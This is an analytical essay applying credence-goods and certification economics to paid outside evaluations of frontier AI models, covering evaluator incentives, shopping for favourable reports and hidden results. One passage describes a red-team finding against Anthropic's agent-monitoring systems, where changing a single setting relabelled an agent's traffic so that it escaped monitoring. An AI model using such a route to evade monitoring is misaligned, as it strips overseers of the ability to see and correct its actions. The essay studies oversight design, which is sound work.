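Sellers hardly ever posted equal markups. When buyers and sellers were paired at random with verifiability alone, only about 4% of the price pairs had equal markups, and about 95% had a larger markup on the low-quality service. The most popular prices were 6 for the low-quality service and 8 for the high-quality one. These prices look fair because an honest seller and the buyer would each earn 3 points on average, but the seller makes 4 points on the low-quality service and only 2 on the high-quality one, and so earns more by undertreating.

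Equal markups often failed to keep sellers honest, even when sellers chose them. At prices of 4 and 8, sellers earn 2 points whichever service they provide. A buyer who needs only the low-quality service earns 6 points if the seller provides it and 2 if the seller provides the high-quality service instead. Sellers at these prices provided the unnecessary service 38% of the time.

Dulleck and colleagues think that some sellers disliked earning less than their customers. With equal markups, such a seller can lower the customer's earnings to match their own without losing anything, so the theory's assumption that an indifferent expert will be honest no longer holds. Under liability alone, an unnecessary high-quality service costs the seller 4 points and doesn't change the buyer's bill, so an envious seller has no reason to provide it. Other sellers were kinder than the theory assumed. With neither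 protection, 27% of those in random pairs gave the right service in all 16 rounds.

The experiment compares buyers who had no choice of seller with buyers who could choose among four, so it doesn't test whether eight sellers would have behaved better than four. Students may also behave differently from professionals. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a later laboratory study in which car mechanics were more likely than other participants to provide unnecessary services.

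Their review also covers field studies, which find plenty of fraud in markets where customers can choose their expert. A patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 recommended treatment. In undercover visits to garages, more than half the repairs were unnecessary. In another study, about 45% of taxi drivers took at least a short detour and 11% overcharged, although meters and payment on arrival give passengers something close to both protections. Having rivals therefore isn't enough to make experts honest, but these figures can't show whether fraud would be more or less common with fewer rivals.

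### When careful work is invisible

In the laboratory, competition with liability pushed prices so low that sellers earned less than they would have by staying out of the market. The low prices didn't make the diagnosis worse, because it was free and always correct. But in many real markets an expert has to work to find out what is wrong, and the customer can't see how hard the expert tried.

*Second Opinions and Price Competition* (Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, 2003) studies a market of this kind, in which experts compete on the terms they offer and customers can get several opinions. In the model, price competition is in tension with experts' effort. The market does worse than it could, even given that no one can observe effort, and controlling prices to limit competition makes people better off overall.

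An example with invented numbers shows one way this could happen. A proper diagnosis takes $40 of a mechanic's time, while guessing "minor" takes no time and is right 70% of the time. If the guess is wrong, a careful mechanic down the road contradicts it and the guesser loses the customer.

| Profit on the repair, before the cost of diagnosis | Careful mechanic earns | Guesser earns on average |
|---|---|---|
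| $150 | $110 | $105 |
| $100 | $60 | $70 |

Mechanics earn more from careful work than from guessing when the profit is $150, but less if competition cuts the profit to $100. Second opinions then lose their value too, because mechanics who all guess "minor" will agree with each other. A price floor can keep the profit high enough to make careful work worthwhile.

Customers can also take a careful expert's diagnosis to a discounter, a cheaper shop that does no diagnosing. *Experts vs. discounters* (2009) finds that if customers could pay for diagnosis under an enforceable contract, experts would beat discounters whenever diagnosis was worth its cost. When customers can't observe the work of diagnosis, experts may be unable to convince them that they will do it, and can lose to discounters even where careful diagnosis would serve people better.

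Price controls did harm in the garage where every mechanic already knew what was wrong with the car, because the controls protected overcharging. The case for limiting price competition therefore depends on whether experts are more likely to lie about what they know or to avoid the work of finding out. Better diagnosis doesn't necessarily solve both problems. Baumann and Rasch find that when experts sometimes fail to recognise minor problems, improving diagnosis may lead to more fraudulent recommendations of major treatment.

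### When customers have to search for prices

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, customers see every price without having to search. In the search model of Cao and colleagues, published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 2026, customers have to visit an expert to learn the price. Liability and verifiability both hold in this model, so experts would be honest if prices were posted. Because prices aren't posted, mechanics may still do unnecessary major repairs.

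Some customers can visit every mechanic at no cost, and they take the cheapest offer. The rest pay for each visit after the first, and buy once another visit isn't worth the expense. Mechanics must therefore choose between low prices, which win the customers who compare everyone, and high prices, which earn more from those who don't.

Suppose there are two mechanics, 30% of customers can compare them for free, and half of all problems are major. Fixing a minor problem is worth $100 to the customer and costs the mechanic nothing. If a second visit costs the other customers $20, then under the model's formula mechanics can charge up to $72 for a minor repair and up to $72 above cost for a major one. The highest possible markups are equal, so mechanics gain nothing by cheating and both are honest.

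But no one will pay more than $100 to fix a minor problem. Once another visit costs more than about $28, that limit stops the markup on minor repairs from rising any further, while the markup on major repairs can keep rising, so cheating becomes profitable.

Above that point, cheaper visits can either increase or reduce cheating. The next table shows Cao and colleagues' numerical examples in dollars. The rows for visits costing $33 and $100 come from applying their formula to the same two markets.

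| Mechanic's cost of a major repair | Cost of another visit | Number of mechanics | Share of minor problems on which mechanics cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $35 | 2 | 12% |
| $10 | $33 | 2 | 1% |
| $10 | $35 | 5 | 72% |
| $300 | $120 | 2 | 46% |
| $300 | $100 | 2 | 62% |
| $300 | $120 | 5 | 35% |

A customer can gain from visiting another mechanic because the next one may charge less for the same repair or be honest about a minor problem. The market settles where, for customers deciding whether to keep looking, another visit is worth what it costs. When major repairs cost $300, finding an honest mechanic saves a lot. More cheating makes honest mechanics harder to find, which lowers the value of another visit, so if visits become cheaper, the market settles at more cheating. When major repairs cost only $10, price differences matter more. Those differences grow as cheating spreads, which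 raises the value of another visit, so cheaper visits go with less cheating.

At these search costs, every mechanic in the $300 market could also cheat every time. In both markets, cheaper visits make every mechanic honest only if a visit costs about $28 or less.

The number of mechanics affects honesty here, unlike in Wolinsky's market of specialists. Increasing the number from two to five raises cheating from 12% to 72% in the $10 market but lowers it from 46% to 35% in the $300 market. More mechanics also make complete honesty harder to reach, since the highest search cost at which everyone is honest falls from about $28 with two mechanics to $25 with three and $23 with four.

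Complete honesty also requires that some customers compare all the mechanics for free. If every customer had to pay for a second visit, mechanics could charge the monopoly price, however small that payment was. Complete honesty requires verifiability too, meaning that mechanics can't bill for a major repair after doing a minor one. Without it, Cao and colleagues find that some cheating would remain even if search were very cheap. Verifiability had little effect in the laboratory, but buyers there could already see every price.

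Experiments on advice suggest that the quality of a second opinion matters as well as its cost. In the four experiments in *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions*, Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew a second opinion was available. The bias grew when they knew the second opinion was poor, and shrank when they knew it was good and easy to get.

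## What changes when the party being assessed is the customer?

The car owner in Wolinsky's model knows less than the mechanic, wants the truth, pays the bill, and is left without a working car if the mechanic gets it wrong. When AI developers pay for their own assessments, no single party is in all four of these positions.

| | Car owner | AI developer | Relying party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows less than the expert | Yes | Often not | Yes |
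| Can profit from a false "all clear" | No | Yes | No |
| Pays, and can go elsewhere | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bears the cost of a mistake | All of it | Part of it | Much of the rest |

In the model, mechanics always know more than the owner, but evaluators often know less about an AI model than the company that hired them. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), most outside evaluators have tested models through an external interface, without access to the developer's internal systems. However, developers don't know everything. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found weaknesses Anthropic hadn't known about. In one case, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it escaped monitoring altogether.

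A developer can benefit from a false assessment that its model is safe. It can release on schedule, sell to customers who ask for an outside assessment, and profit for as long as the danger stays hidden. Car owners would also rather hear that a problem is minor than major, but a false diagnosis doesn't help them because the car still won't start.

Like the car owner, the developer pays the expert, but this makes the problem worse. In *Competitive Information Provision in Sequential Search Markets*, Chhabra, Das and Sarne (2014) study experts who advise used-car buyers and have no reason to misreport because the buyer pays them. They contrast these experts with credit raters, who are paid by the party they rate and may rate generously to stay in business. Removing the fee would not be enough to fix this for AI. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations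 for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers control the terms whether they pay evaluators or merely invite them.

How much the developer wants the truth depends on its share of the damage. Suppose an evaluator finds a weakness that would cost $50 million in delays to fix. Left alone, it has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage, or $200 million on average. For society as a whole, the fix is clearly worth making. But if the developer would bear only 10% of the damage, ignoring the weakness costs it $20 million on average, so it saves $30 million by releasing the model as it is. The developer gains from the fix only if its share of the damage is greater than

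F / (pL) = 50 / 200 = 25%

where F is the cost of the fix, p the chance of damage and L the size of the damage. These numbers are invented, but they suggest which findings a developer will welcome. If a model gives its subscribers wrong answers, they cancel, and the developer bears much of the cost. If it breaks into a stranger's servers, most of the cost may fall on the stranger.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer briefly mention a similar split in medicine, where the insurer pays and the patient suffers from bad treatment. They suggest that insurers may want to collude with doctors to undertreat expensive patients, as long as no one can prove it. They note that their model leaves such effects out.

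### The second opinion works backwards

Car owners and AI developers can both stop after a good assessment and try someone else after a bad one. This protects car owners because mechanics profit from overstating problems, while liability makes it expensive for them to call a major problem minor. An owner can therefore believe a mechanic who says the problem is minor, while a major diagnosis is worth a second opinion.

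An evaluator paid by the developer it assesses gains little by inventing a danger, but it may win the next contract by overlooking one. Its favourable findings are therefore the ones that need checking, and a developer that only wants a favourable report has no reason to check them. Unfavourable findings are more believable, but they send the developer to a rival evaluator.

This can mislead readers even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose 20 of every 100 models are dangerous. Each evaluator catches 70% of the dangerous models and never flags a safe one, and the evaluators' misses are independent of each other.

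| What happens | Models that look safe to readers | Dangerous models among them |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator tests every model, and readers see every report | 86 | 6 (7%) |
| Two evaluators test every model, and readers see both reports | About 82 | About 2 (2%) |
| The developer hires a second evaluator only after bad news, and publishes only a favourable report | About 90 | About 10 (11%) |

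A second evaluator makes a clean record more reliable if readers see both reports, and less reliable if the developer can hide the first. In the last row, the second evaluator examines the 14 models that the first one flagged and misses about four. The developer then publishes clean reports on those models, even though the first evaluator found them dangerous.

Real evaluators sometimes raise false alarms, so a developer may have a good reason to seek a second opinion. The developer may also have fixed the problem before the second assessment, in which case the second report describes a different version of the model. Readers can distinguish these cases from shopping for a favorable report only if they know about the first report. METR (2026) gave readers this information when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published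 both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix listing the differences.

### Can readers check what the evaluator did?

For an AI assessment, verifiability would mean that readers know what access the evaluator had, how much work it did and which version of the model it tested. The developer knows much of this because it grants access and sets the schedule, but the people relying on the assessment mostly don't.

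*Audit Cards* examined 20 evaluation reports from October 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. Only seven described the access, computing power or time available to the evaluators. Three covered how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and these mostly described the people hired to provide a human comparison. None explained what would make its results out of date. Readers of most of these reports could not have told a thorough test from a quick one, though reporting may have improved since then.

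The version assessed matters because a model changes during development and after release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version shortly before release could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined. Without that limit, a developer could keep advertising an assessment of a model it has since changed.

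More access makes evaluators' conclusions better informed but can also make them harder for readers to check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so Anthropic wants outside evaluators to examine it and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Buck of Redwood Research, which also assesses AI developers, uses the term "evidence-laundering" for basing a report's conclusion on facts that the report doesn't state. Buck doesn't mean this as an insult, since the practice can let the public learn from evidence that a developer would never publish.

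METR's 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report shows how an evaluator can partly make up for evidence it can't publish. METR listed the confidential material it had seen. It had also asked Anthropic to confirm assumptions that its judgement was likely to depend on, but it couldn't publish the answers at the time. Readers could learn what kind of evidence METR had, but they had to trust METR about what some of it showed.

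### Does the evaluator answer for a missed danger?

For AI, liability would stop an evaluator from running a shallow test when only a deep one could find the danger.

No one seems well placed to enforce this today. A mechanic's customer has reason to complain if the car still won't start, but a developer that wanted a lenient report and got one does not. The people whom the model harms usually have no contract with the evaluator, and they would struggle to prove that it was at fault. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe the same difficulty in medicine, where treatment sometimes fails by chance, so a patient's continued illness doesn't prove that the doctor was at fault.

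Full liability could also do harm, because few evaluators could pay for a $20 billion disaster and many would refuse the work. Charnock and colleagues include legal protections for evaluators among the terms to settle before an assessment begins. A narrower rule could hold evaluators responsible for careless work, even if no disaster follows. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body check samples of evaluators' work and make them redo unsupported analysis at their own expense. Such oversight is still new, so evaluators mainly risk their reputations, which a missed danger damages only if someone discovers it.

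### Can the developer leave after seeing the draft?

In the garage, commitment kept the customer with the expert who made the diagnosis, which protected the flat price. If an AI developer likewise had to keep its evaluator and let it publish, the developer couldn't escape an unfavorable draft by hiring someone else.

Developers take part voluntarily, as Brundage and colleagues note, and have generally made no such commitment, although contracts differ.

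Evaluators who work inside a developer's offices may be harder to replace, because a new evaluator would have to spend months learning the company's systems. But the arrangement can also make evaluators more dependent on the developer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and evaluators have discussed ways to protect trade secrets, including a ban on working inside two AI companies at once. If the ban covered whole organisations, an evaluator could have only one such client at a time, while the developer would still be free to replace the evaluator.

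### Shallow tests at a low price

Parties that rely on an assessment can verify little of the evaluator's work and have almost no way to hold the evaluator liable. There is also generally no guarantee that a developer will stay with an evaluator that gives it bad news. The closest case in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's framework is a garage whose customers can neither verify the repair nor hold the garage liable, and where every car gets the minor repair.

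For AI, suppose a thorough assessment costs $2 million and a shallow one costs $200,000. The developer gains $3 million in extra business if readers believe the assessment is thorough, and $500,000 if they believe it is shallow.

| What readers believe | Developer's gain from a shallow assessment | Developer's gain from a thorough assessment |
|---|---|---|
| It was thorough | $2.8 million | $1 million |
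| It was shallow | $300,000 | Loss of $1.5 million |

If readers can't tell which assessment took place, the shallow one saves the developer $1.8 million and is less likely to produce bad news. A developer that cares only about the public statement will therefore buy the shallow one, and competition among evaluators will push its price towards $200,000. Two evaluators are enough to produce this result, and adding more would not change it unless one of them could prove that its work was thorough.

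Garage customers know that they will get a minor repair, and they pay accordingly. Readers of AI assessments may take longer to realize that the assessments are shallow, since a dangerous model may work well for years, so evaluators can keep selling shallow assessments as thorough ones. If readers do realize this, they will stop giving extra credit to any assessment, including the thorough ones. A developer that would have paid $2 million for a provably thorough assessment then has no reason to buy a thorough one for publication.

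This prediction is about profit-seeking evaluators in a competitive market and doesn't describe every evaluator working today. After people began describing METR's early work as auditing, *Clarifying METR's auditing role* stated that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, that it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and that non-disclosure agreements covered the work. An evaluator that cared only about sales would have had little reason to correct such a flattering mistake. But a licensing system could bring in many firms with less interest in safety research. Kalkar and colleagues worry that a lucrative market could reduce evaluation to streamlined checklists.

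### Customers who want the truth

Wolinsky's reasoning still applies when the buyer needs the assessment to be right. A developer looking for faults before release can be such a customer, and it has reason to hire a rival evaluator that finds more problems. The developer might also suspect an evaluator of exaggerating faults to sell more work, and a second opinion helps guard against that, as it does with car repairs.

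When the customer is the party being assessed, an honest diagnosis doesn't guarantee disclosure. Wolinsky's mechanics tell the truth to the owner, who has no duty to tell anyone else. Developers may also avoid some useful inquiries because, as Charnock and colleagues note, sharing internal documents with evaluators can expose them to compelled disclosure in legal proceedings.

A company that uses another company's model can also be an ordinary customer of the evaluator. If it pays for a test of a model that will draft its emails, it wants the test to be accurate because it suffers if the emails are bad. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of one model that both drafts emails and screens job applicants. The company has less reason to want an accurate test for screening, since much of the harm from a bad model falls on applicants it wrongly rejects.

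An evaluator that also sells fixes has the same reason to exaggerate problems as Wolinsky's mechanics. Kalkar and colleagues would prevent this by banning evaluators from selling fixes or advice to the companies they assess. Competition can also help, because the developer can get a second opinion from another evaluator before paying for a fix.

But the firm may not be able to get a proper test. In Chhabra and colleagues' model, a buyer can consult only one expert about each car, partly because the owner may not let several mechanics inspect it. AI developers have similar power over their customers' evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues say that companies using AI rarely have the information they would need from the developer to test a model properly in their own setting.

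### Would developers pay for a strict evaluator?

Developers want people to believe their safety claims, and a report from a lenient evaluator convinces no one. On this view, competition would reward strict evaluators even though developers pay them. A developer with a safe model should pay extra for a strict evaluator, and its rivals would then have to do the same or look as if they had something to hide.

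There is some evidence that Anthropic wants more than a flattering statement from its evaluators. It says that it wants to be publicly accountable, that its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. A company that wanted only flattery would have little reason to invite an evaluator that is free to publish its results.

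But the argument works only if readers can tell strict evaluators from lenient ones. In the earlier example, 20 of every 100 models were dangerous and evaluators caught 70% of them. If those evaluators are strict and lenient ones catch only 10%, a model that passes a strict assessment has a 7% chance of being dangerous, while one that passes a lenient assessment has an 18% chance. A strict evaluator's report is therefore worth much more if readers know which evaluators are strict.

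If readers don't know which evaluator is strict, and each type tests half the models, they have to assume the same 13% chance for every model that passes. The developer that hired the strict evaluator gets too little credit, and the one that hired the lenient evaluator gets too much. The strict evaluator also costs more and is more likely to find something embarrassing. Developers that buy assessments for their public value will increasingly choose lenient evaluators, which makes every favourable report less believable.

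Chhabra and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that buyers know how accurate each expert is. In some cases in their model, the buyer and both experts benefit when the better expert improves. Readers of AI assessments have much less information about evaluators' accuracy. They can check whether an evaluator owns shares in the developer or has the right to publish, but an independent evaluator can still be careless. A history of harsh reports is ambiguous, because the evaluator may have tested unusually bad models. Later tests by others would be better evidence if they showed which evaluators had missed faults.

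Promises of independence are also hard for outsiders to judge. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets, which is a legitimate concern, but a person familiar with past dealings said trade secrets can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk.

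Readers must also be willing to penalise developers that publish nothing. Otherwise a developer with a dangerous model can avoid both strict and lenient evaluators and lose little. Buck describes why this is difficult for organisations that rate developers. If they rate secretive developers on a best guess, a developer that is worse than it looks gains by staying secretive. If they assume the worst, the developer can dismiss the rating as uninformed. AI Lab Watch, a rating project, initially gave Google a poor security score because Google had disclosed little, which made the ratings less credible to some Google DeepMind employees.

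## Do competing certifiers reveal more than a single one?

A developer with a bad result can stay silent if readers don't hold silence against it. According to an old argument in economics, readers will judge silence so harshly that no developer stays silent.

Suppose five developers each have an honest outside assessment of their own model. If buyers knew the results, they would pay 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the models, where the unit could be $100 million. If no developer publishes, buyers offer the average, 0.5, for each model. The developer with the 0.9 model therefore publishes to get a higher price. The average of the other four is 0.4, so the developer with the 0.7 model publishes too, which lowers the average to 0.3. This continues until only the developer with the 0.1 model is silent, and buyers know that its model is worth 0.1.

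Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981. If it worked for AI, the number of evaluators would hardly matter, because one honest evaluator would be enough to get every result disclosed. But Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind it, several of them strong.

One assumption is that publishing costs nothing. Suppose instead that publishing costs 0.1 and quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Developers with quality below 0.2 stay silent. Buyers value the silent models at 0.1 on average, so a developer at 0.2 gets 0.1 whether it publishes or not. When quality is evenly spread like this, the cut-off is twice the cost of publishing.

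Another assumption is that buyers know the seller has a result. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if they don't, sellers with poor results can hide them. Suppose 75 of 100 developers have had their models assessed, 25 haven't, and buyers can't tell which are which. The 25 developers with results below a third now hide them. Their models are worth a sixth on average and the unassessed ones a half, so buyers pay a third for a model with no published result, and no developer hiding a result would gain by publishing it.

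Buyers also have to notice that a result is missing. Dranove and Jin give the example of restaurants, which usually have not shown customers their hygiene reports until regulation required it. Sellers may also all stay silent if disclosure would scare customers away from the whole industry, as with cigarette makers and the long-term harm of smoking. And the argument assumes a single scale of quality, but an AI model may be safe in one respect and dangerous in another.

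### A certifier that reveals nothing

So far we have assumed that developers already have their results. In practice they have to buy them from a certifier, the usual term in this literature for an outside body that vouches for quality. The certifier may have its own reasons to reveal more or less.

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies certifiers that can discover a seller's quality, which the seller already knows, and choose what to tell buyers. Each certifier announces a fee and a disclosure policy and sticks to both. If there is only one certifier and quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the certifier charges 0.5 and reveals only that the seller hired it.

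Sellers pay because buyers assume that any product without a certificate is the worst one, worth 0. When every seller has a certificate, buyers learn nothing about quality from it, so they pay the average value of 0.5. A seller whose product is worth 0.2 and one whose product is worth 0.9 both gain 0.5 from the certificate and pay 0.5 for it, so the certifier collects everything that buyers pay.

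Publishing the true quality would be much less profitable. A fee works like a cost of publishing, so the best flat fee, 0.25, would keep out every seller with quality below 0.5. It would bring in 0.125 per seller in the market, a quarter of what the certifier earns by revealing nothing. Lizzeri's more general result is that a monopoly certifier reveals only whether quality meets some minimal standard. A system card that says only that independent experts tested the model comes close to this level of disclosure.

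The flat fee matters here because a monopoly certifier could earn just as much while publishing everything if its fee could rise with the result (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023, *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*). It would charge 0.2 to the seller worth 0.2 and 0.9 to the seller worth 0.9. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators proposed flat fees to discourage rating agencies from inflating their ratings. But in this model, where certifiers can't lie, a flat fee makes the market less transparent. The AI Evaluator Forum wants a rule similar to a flat fee, a ban on payment that depends on findings, and OpenAI says it follows one.

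Sellers in Lizzeri's model have nothing to learn from the certifier, but AI developers sometimes do. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) studies sellers who know only how likely their product is to be good. In the paper's main example, the certifier runs no tests. It offers the same empty certificate at many prices and lets buyers see which price each seller chose. A seller with an 80% chance of high quality pays 0.64, and one with a 50% chance pays 0.25. Buyers can work out the chance from the price, so they learn everything the sellers knew, but the certifier adds no new information about quality.

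Testing costs the certifier nothing in this model, but giving weak sellers an informative test would reduce its profit. Strong sellers, confident of doing well on the test, would pose as weak ones, and the certifier would have to offer them a discount to stop them. Celik and Strausz conclude that a single certifier provides too little new information. That could be a serious loss for AI, since an outside test is most useful when it finds something the developer didn't know.

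### How a rival can force the results out

Lizzeri also shows that competition among certifiers can lead to full revelation, and the same example suggests why. The seller worth 0.9 keeps nothing after paying the monopolist. Suppose a rival offers to publish the seller's exact quality for 0.1. The seller switches because it would then keep 0.8. Other good sellers do the same, which lowers the average quality of those still holding the empty certificate, so more sellers leave. The old certifier can't win them back even by offering its certificate for free, because buyers now associate it with the lower-quality sellers who remain.

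When the rival charges 0.1, every seller with quality above 0.2 gets its quality published. Another certifier could undercut that fee, and the cut-off falls towards zero as the fee does.

Competition can do this only if buyers know each certifier's disclosure policy. Otherwise, they couldn't tell an informative certificate from an empty one. The fee also has to fall to zero, which it can't do if testing costs money. Dranove and Jin call the role of competition ambiguous. They report that without perfect competition, having several certifiers does not lead to full information, because certifiers can earn more from weak sellers by grading vaguely.

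### Clients who can hide their ratings

In January 2003 the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave its first corporate governance rating to a US company, the mortgage firm Fannie Mae. Companies could see their ratings before deciding whether to publish them, and the agency promised not to reveal who had asked for one. The agency said that most companies kept their ratings private.

*The Ownership of Ratings* (Faure-Grimaud, Peyrache and Quesada, 2007) models certifiers that never lie but can withhold a rating. Each firm has a rough idea of its own quality, which a certifier can determine exactly, at a cost. Once both know the result, they can renegotiate their contract, including whether to publish the rating.

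Suppose a rating costs the certifier 0.1 to produce. A monopoly certifier rates every firm, publishes every rating, and charges each firm the full value of its rating. It even rates a firm worth 0.05, at a loss of 0.05, because this makes being unrated look worse and so raises what all the other firms will pay.

Two competing certifiers would undercut each other on any profitable client, so both charge 0.1 and neither has profits from other clients to cover such losses. If firms know their own quality exactly, those below 0.2 don't buy a rating. Competition therefore leads to fewer published ratings, because the worst firms go unrated.

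Some firms also hide their ratings if they are unsure enough of their own quality. In the model, when a firm's estimate of its quality can be wrong by up to 0.2 in either direction, about 78 of 100 firms buy a rating from one of the competing certifiers, and about 2 of those 78 are disappointed and hide it. They can do this only because the public can't see who hired a certifier. If it could, unravelling would lead every firm that bought a rating to publish it.

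| | Ratings published per 100 firms, one certifier | Ratings published per 100 firms, two certifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Lizzeri, free testing | 0 | Up to 100 |
| Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, firms know their quality | 100 | 80 |
| Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, estimates wrong by up to 0.2 | 100 | 76 |

The numbers depend on quality being evenly spread, but Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that competition also reduces the number of published ratings under a wider set of assumptions. They don't conclude that monopoly is simply better, because their monopolist takes all the value a firm creates, which leaves the firm no reason to improve. When certifiers compete, a rated firm keeps everything above the fee.

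### Where the two models part

The table shows that the two models differ mainly on the single certifier, because they treat renegotiation differently. In Lizzeri's model, buyers pay 0.5 for a product worth 0.9 because the certifier has promised to publish nothing. The seller would pay up to 0.4 more to have the result published, and the certifier would gain by accepting, but it can't go back on its policy. If it could, the best sellers would pay to publish, the average value of the remaining products would fall, and the next-best sellers would then pay too, and so on.

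Renegotiation describes AI evaluation better than advance commitment does. A developer with a favorable report will want to quote it in the system card, and few evaluators would have reason to object. A developer with a poor report can often withhold it, because contracts like OpenAI's require the developer's written approval before an evaluator publishes anything about an unreleased model. Some evaluators do commit in advance, as METR does in its reviews for Anthropic, but they commit to publishing, whereas Lizzeri's monopolist commits to concealment.

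Competition among AI evaluators could still increase disclosure if they refuse fees that depend on the rating. The monopolist that publishes everything relies on such fees to charge strong firms far more than weak ones. Without them, an evaluator has to charge everyone the same. In the example where firms know their quality and a rating costs the certifier 0.1, a single certifier's most profitable flat fee is 0.3 if clients decide what to publish. Only firms with quality above 0.6 would pay it, so readers would see 40 ratings per 100 firms. With two certifiers charging 0.1, they would see 80.

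With flat fees, then, competition doubles the number of published results by making assessments cheaper. The effect would be smaller in AI to the extent that evaluators already refuse payment, and other drawbacks of being assessed, such as a delayed release, may matter more to developers than the fee. The calculation also assumes that every certifier is equally thorough and honest, which competition may undermine. Bouvard and Levy (2018) find that a second certifier strengthens discipline if each seller can use only one, but weakens it if sellers can hold several certifications. AI developers can usually hire several evaluators.

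### A more precise test can tell the market less

Evaluators also differ in how much their tests can reveal. A more informative test may not leave the public better informed, because sellers choose whether to take it.

Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, study a single certifier whose clients don't know the quality of their own products. Clients can buy a test in secret and hide the result. They can also keep the product instead of selling it, and a better product is worth more to keep. The option to keep the product is plausible for AI, since a developer can use a model internally without releasing it.

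Suppose quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a product is worth half as much to the seller as to buyers. An average product is worth 0.25 to a seller who keeps it. The certifier could offer a precise test that reports the exact quality, or a coarse one that reports the exact quality above 0.5 and otherwise only "below 0.5".

| | Precise test | Coarse test |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable fee | About 0.28 | 0.25 |
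| Sellers who take it, per 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Sellers who publish a result, per 100 | 67 | 100 |
| Share of the variation in quality that prices reflect | 75% | 87.5% |

The certifier earns the same revenue from both tests but prefers the precise one because it has to test fewer sellers. The 11 sellers who skip the precise test are average as a group, so they raise the price of products sold without a result to 0.25. This makes the test more valuable to the other 89, who can hide a bad score and still get 0.25. But some excellent products also sell for 0.25 because nobody tested them. The coarse test identifies every product above 0.5. It does not distinguish among products below that, but half of those are worth less than 0.25, and sellers who took the precise test would have hidden those scores anyway.

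Asseyer and Weksler point to real examples that fit this. Credit ratings use about 20 grades, and only about half of US municipal bonds are sold with a rating. The Energy Star label for efficient appliances has far fewer grades and covers 96% of the US dishwasher market. This is weak evidence, though, because bonds and dishwashers differ in many other ways.

Asseyer and Weksler measure how closely prices follow quality across the whole market, but a regulator concerned with safety may only want to find the worst products. In this example, the worst quarter of products all belong to the 33 sellers who stay silent under the precise test. Under the coarse test, they are among the 50 labelled "below 0.5", so the regulator would have more products to search.

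Competition could also bring full disclosure without a coarser test if it lowered the fee enough. Asseyer and Weksler don't model rival certifiers, but in their model every seller may be willing to take the precise test once the fee is 0.25 or less.

### Reading silence in a system card

Suppose a developer releases a model whose system card doesn't mention any outside evaluation. The model may not have had one, or it may have had one that went badly. How worried a reader should be depends largely on how common evaluations are.

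In the earlier example, 20 of every 100 models are dangerous, and evaluators catch 70% of the dangerous ones without ever flagging a safe one. Suppose developers publish clean results, hide bad ones, and are as likely to commission an evaluation of a dangerous model as of a safe one.

| Models evaluated, per 100 | Models with no published evaluation | Dangerous models among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 91 | About 19 (21%) |
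| 50 | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| 90 | About 23 | About 15 (65%) |

Competition could make a developer's silence more informative if it made evaluations cheap enough to become routine. When evaluations are rare, a model with no published result is about as likely to be dangerous as the average model, at 20%, but once they are routine, a missing result is a serious warning. Stahl and Strausz (2017) similarly find that certification bought by sellers is informative even when a seller doesn't use it.

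Readers can infer much more if they know that an evaluation took place. In this example, every model that is known to have been evaluated but has no published result is dangerous. But certifiers often don't tell the public which evaluations took place. In *Fear of Rejection?*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) give several reasons why certifiers may not name unsuccessful applicants, including the applicants' wish to avoid the stigma of rejection.

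By the same reasoning, readers should worry more about a system card that mentions testing by outside experts but omits their findings than about one that doesn't mention outside testing. The developer has admitted that a result exists and chosen not to show it. There may be an innocent reason, such as that the findings would help an attacker, expose trade secrets or describe a weakness the developer has since fixed. But the developer can usually say which reason applies without revealing the details.

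What readers can infer from missing outside results also depends on the developer. A small company may have looked for an evaluator and found none available. If a large company published outside results for three models in a row but not for the fourth, readers have good reason to ask why.

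## How does shopping between evaluators bias what is published?

A developer that publishes one favourable report may have withheld two unfavourable ones. Perhaps all three evaluators were honest, and the developer published the report of the one that happened to miss the problem. Or perhaps one evaluator softened its findings to keep the client, which is called catering. Someone investigating later could look for the withheld reports, which still exist if the developer selected among honest results, but an evaluator that catered to its client may never have put its unfavourable finding in a report.

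Economists have studied both problems mainly in credit ratings, which grade how likely a bond is to default. Since the early 1970s, the company that issues a bond has usually chosen and paid the agency that rates it, much as AI developers choose and pay their evaluators.

### Choosing among honest results

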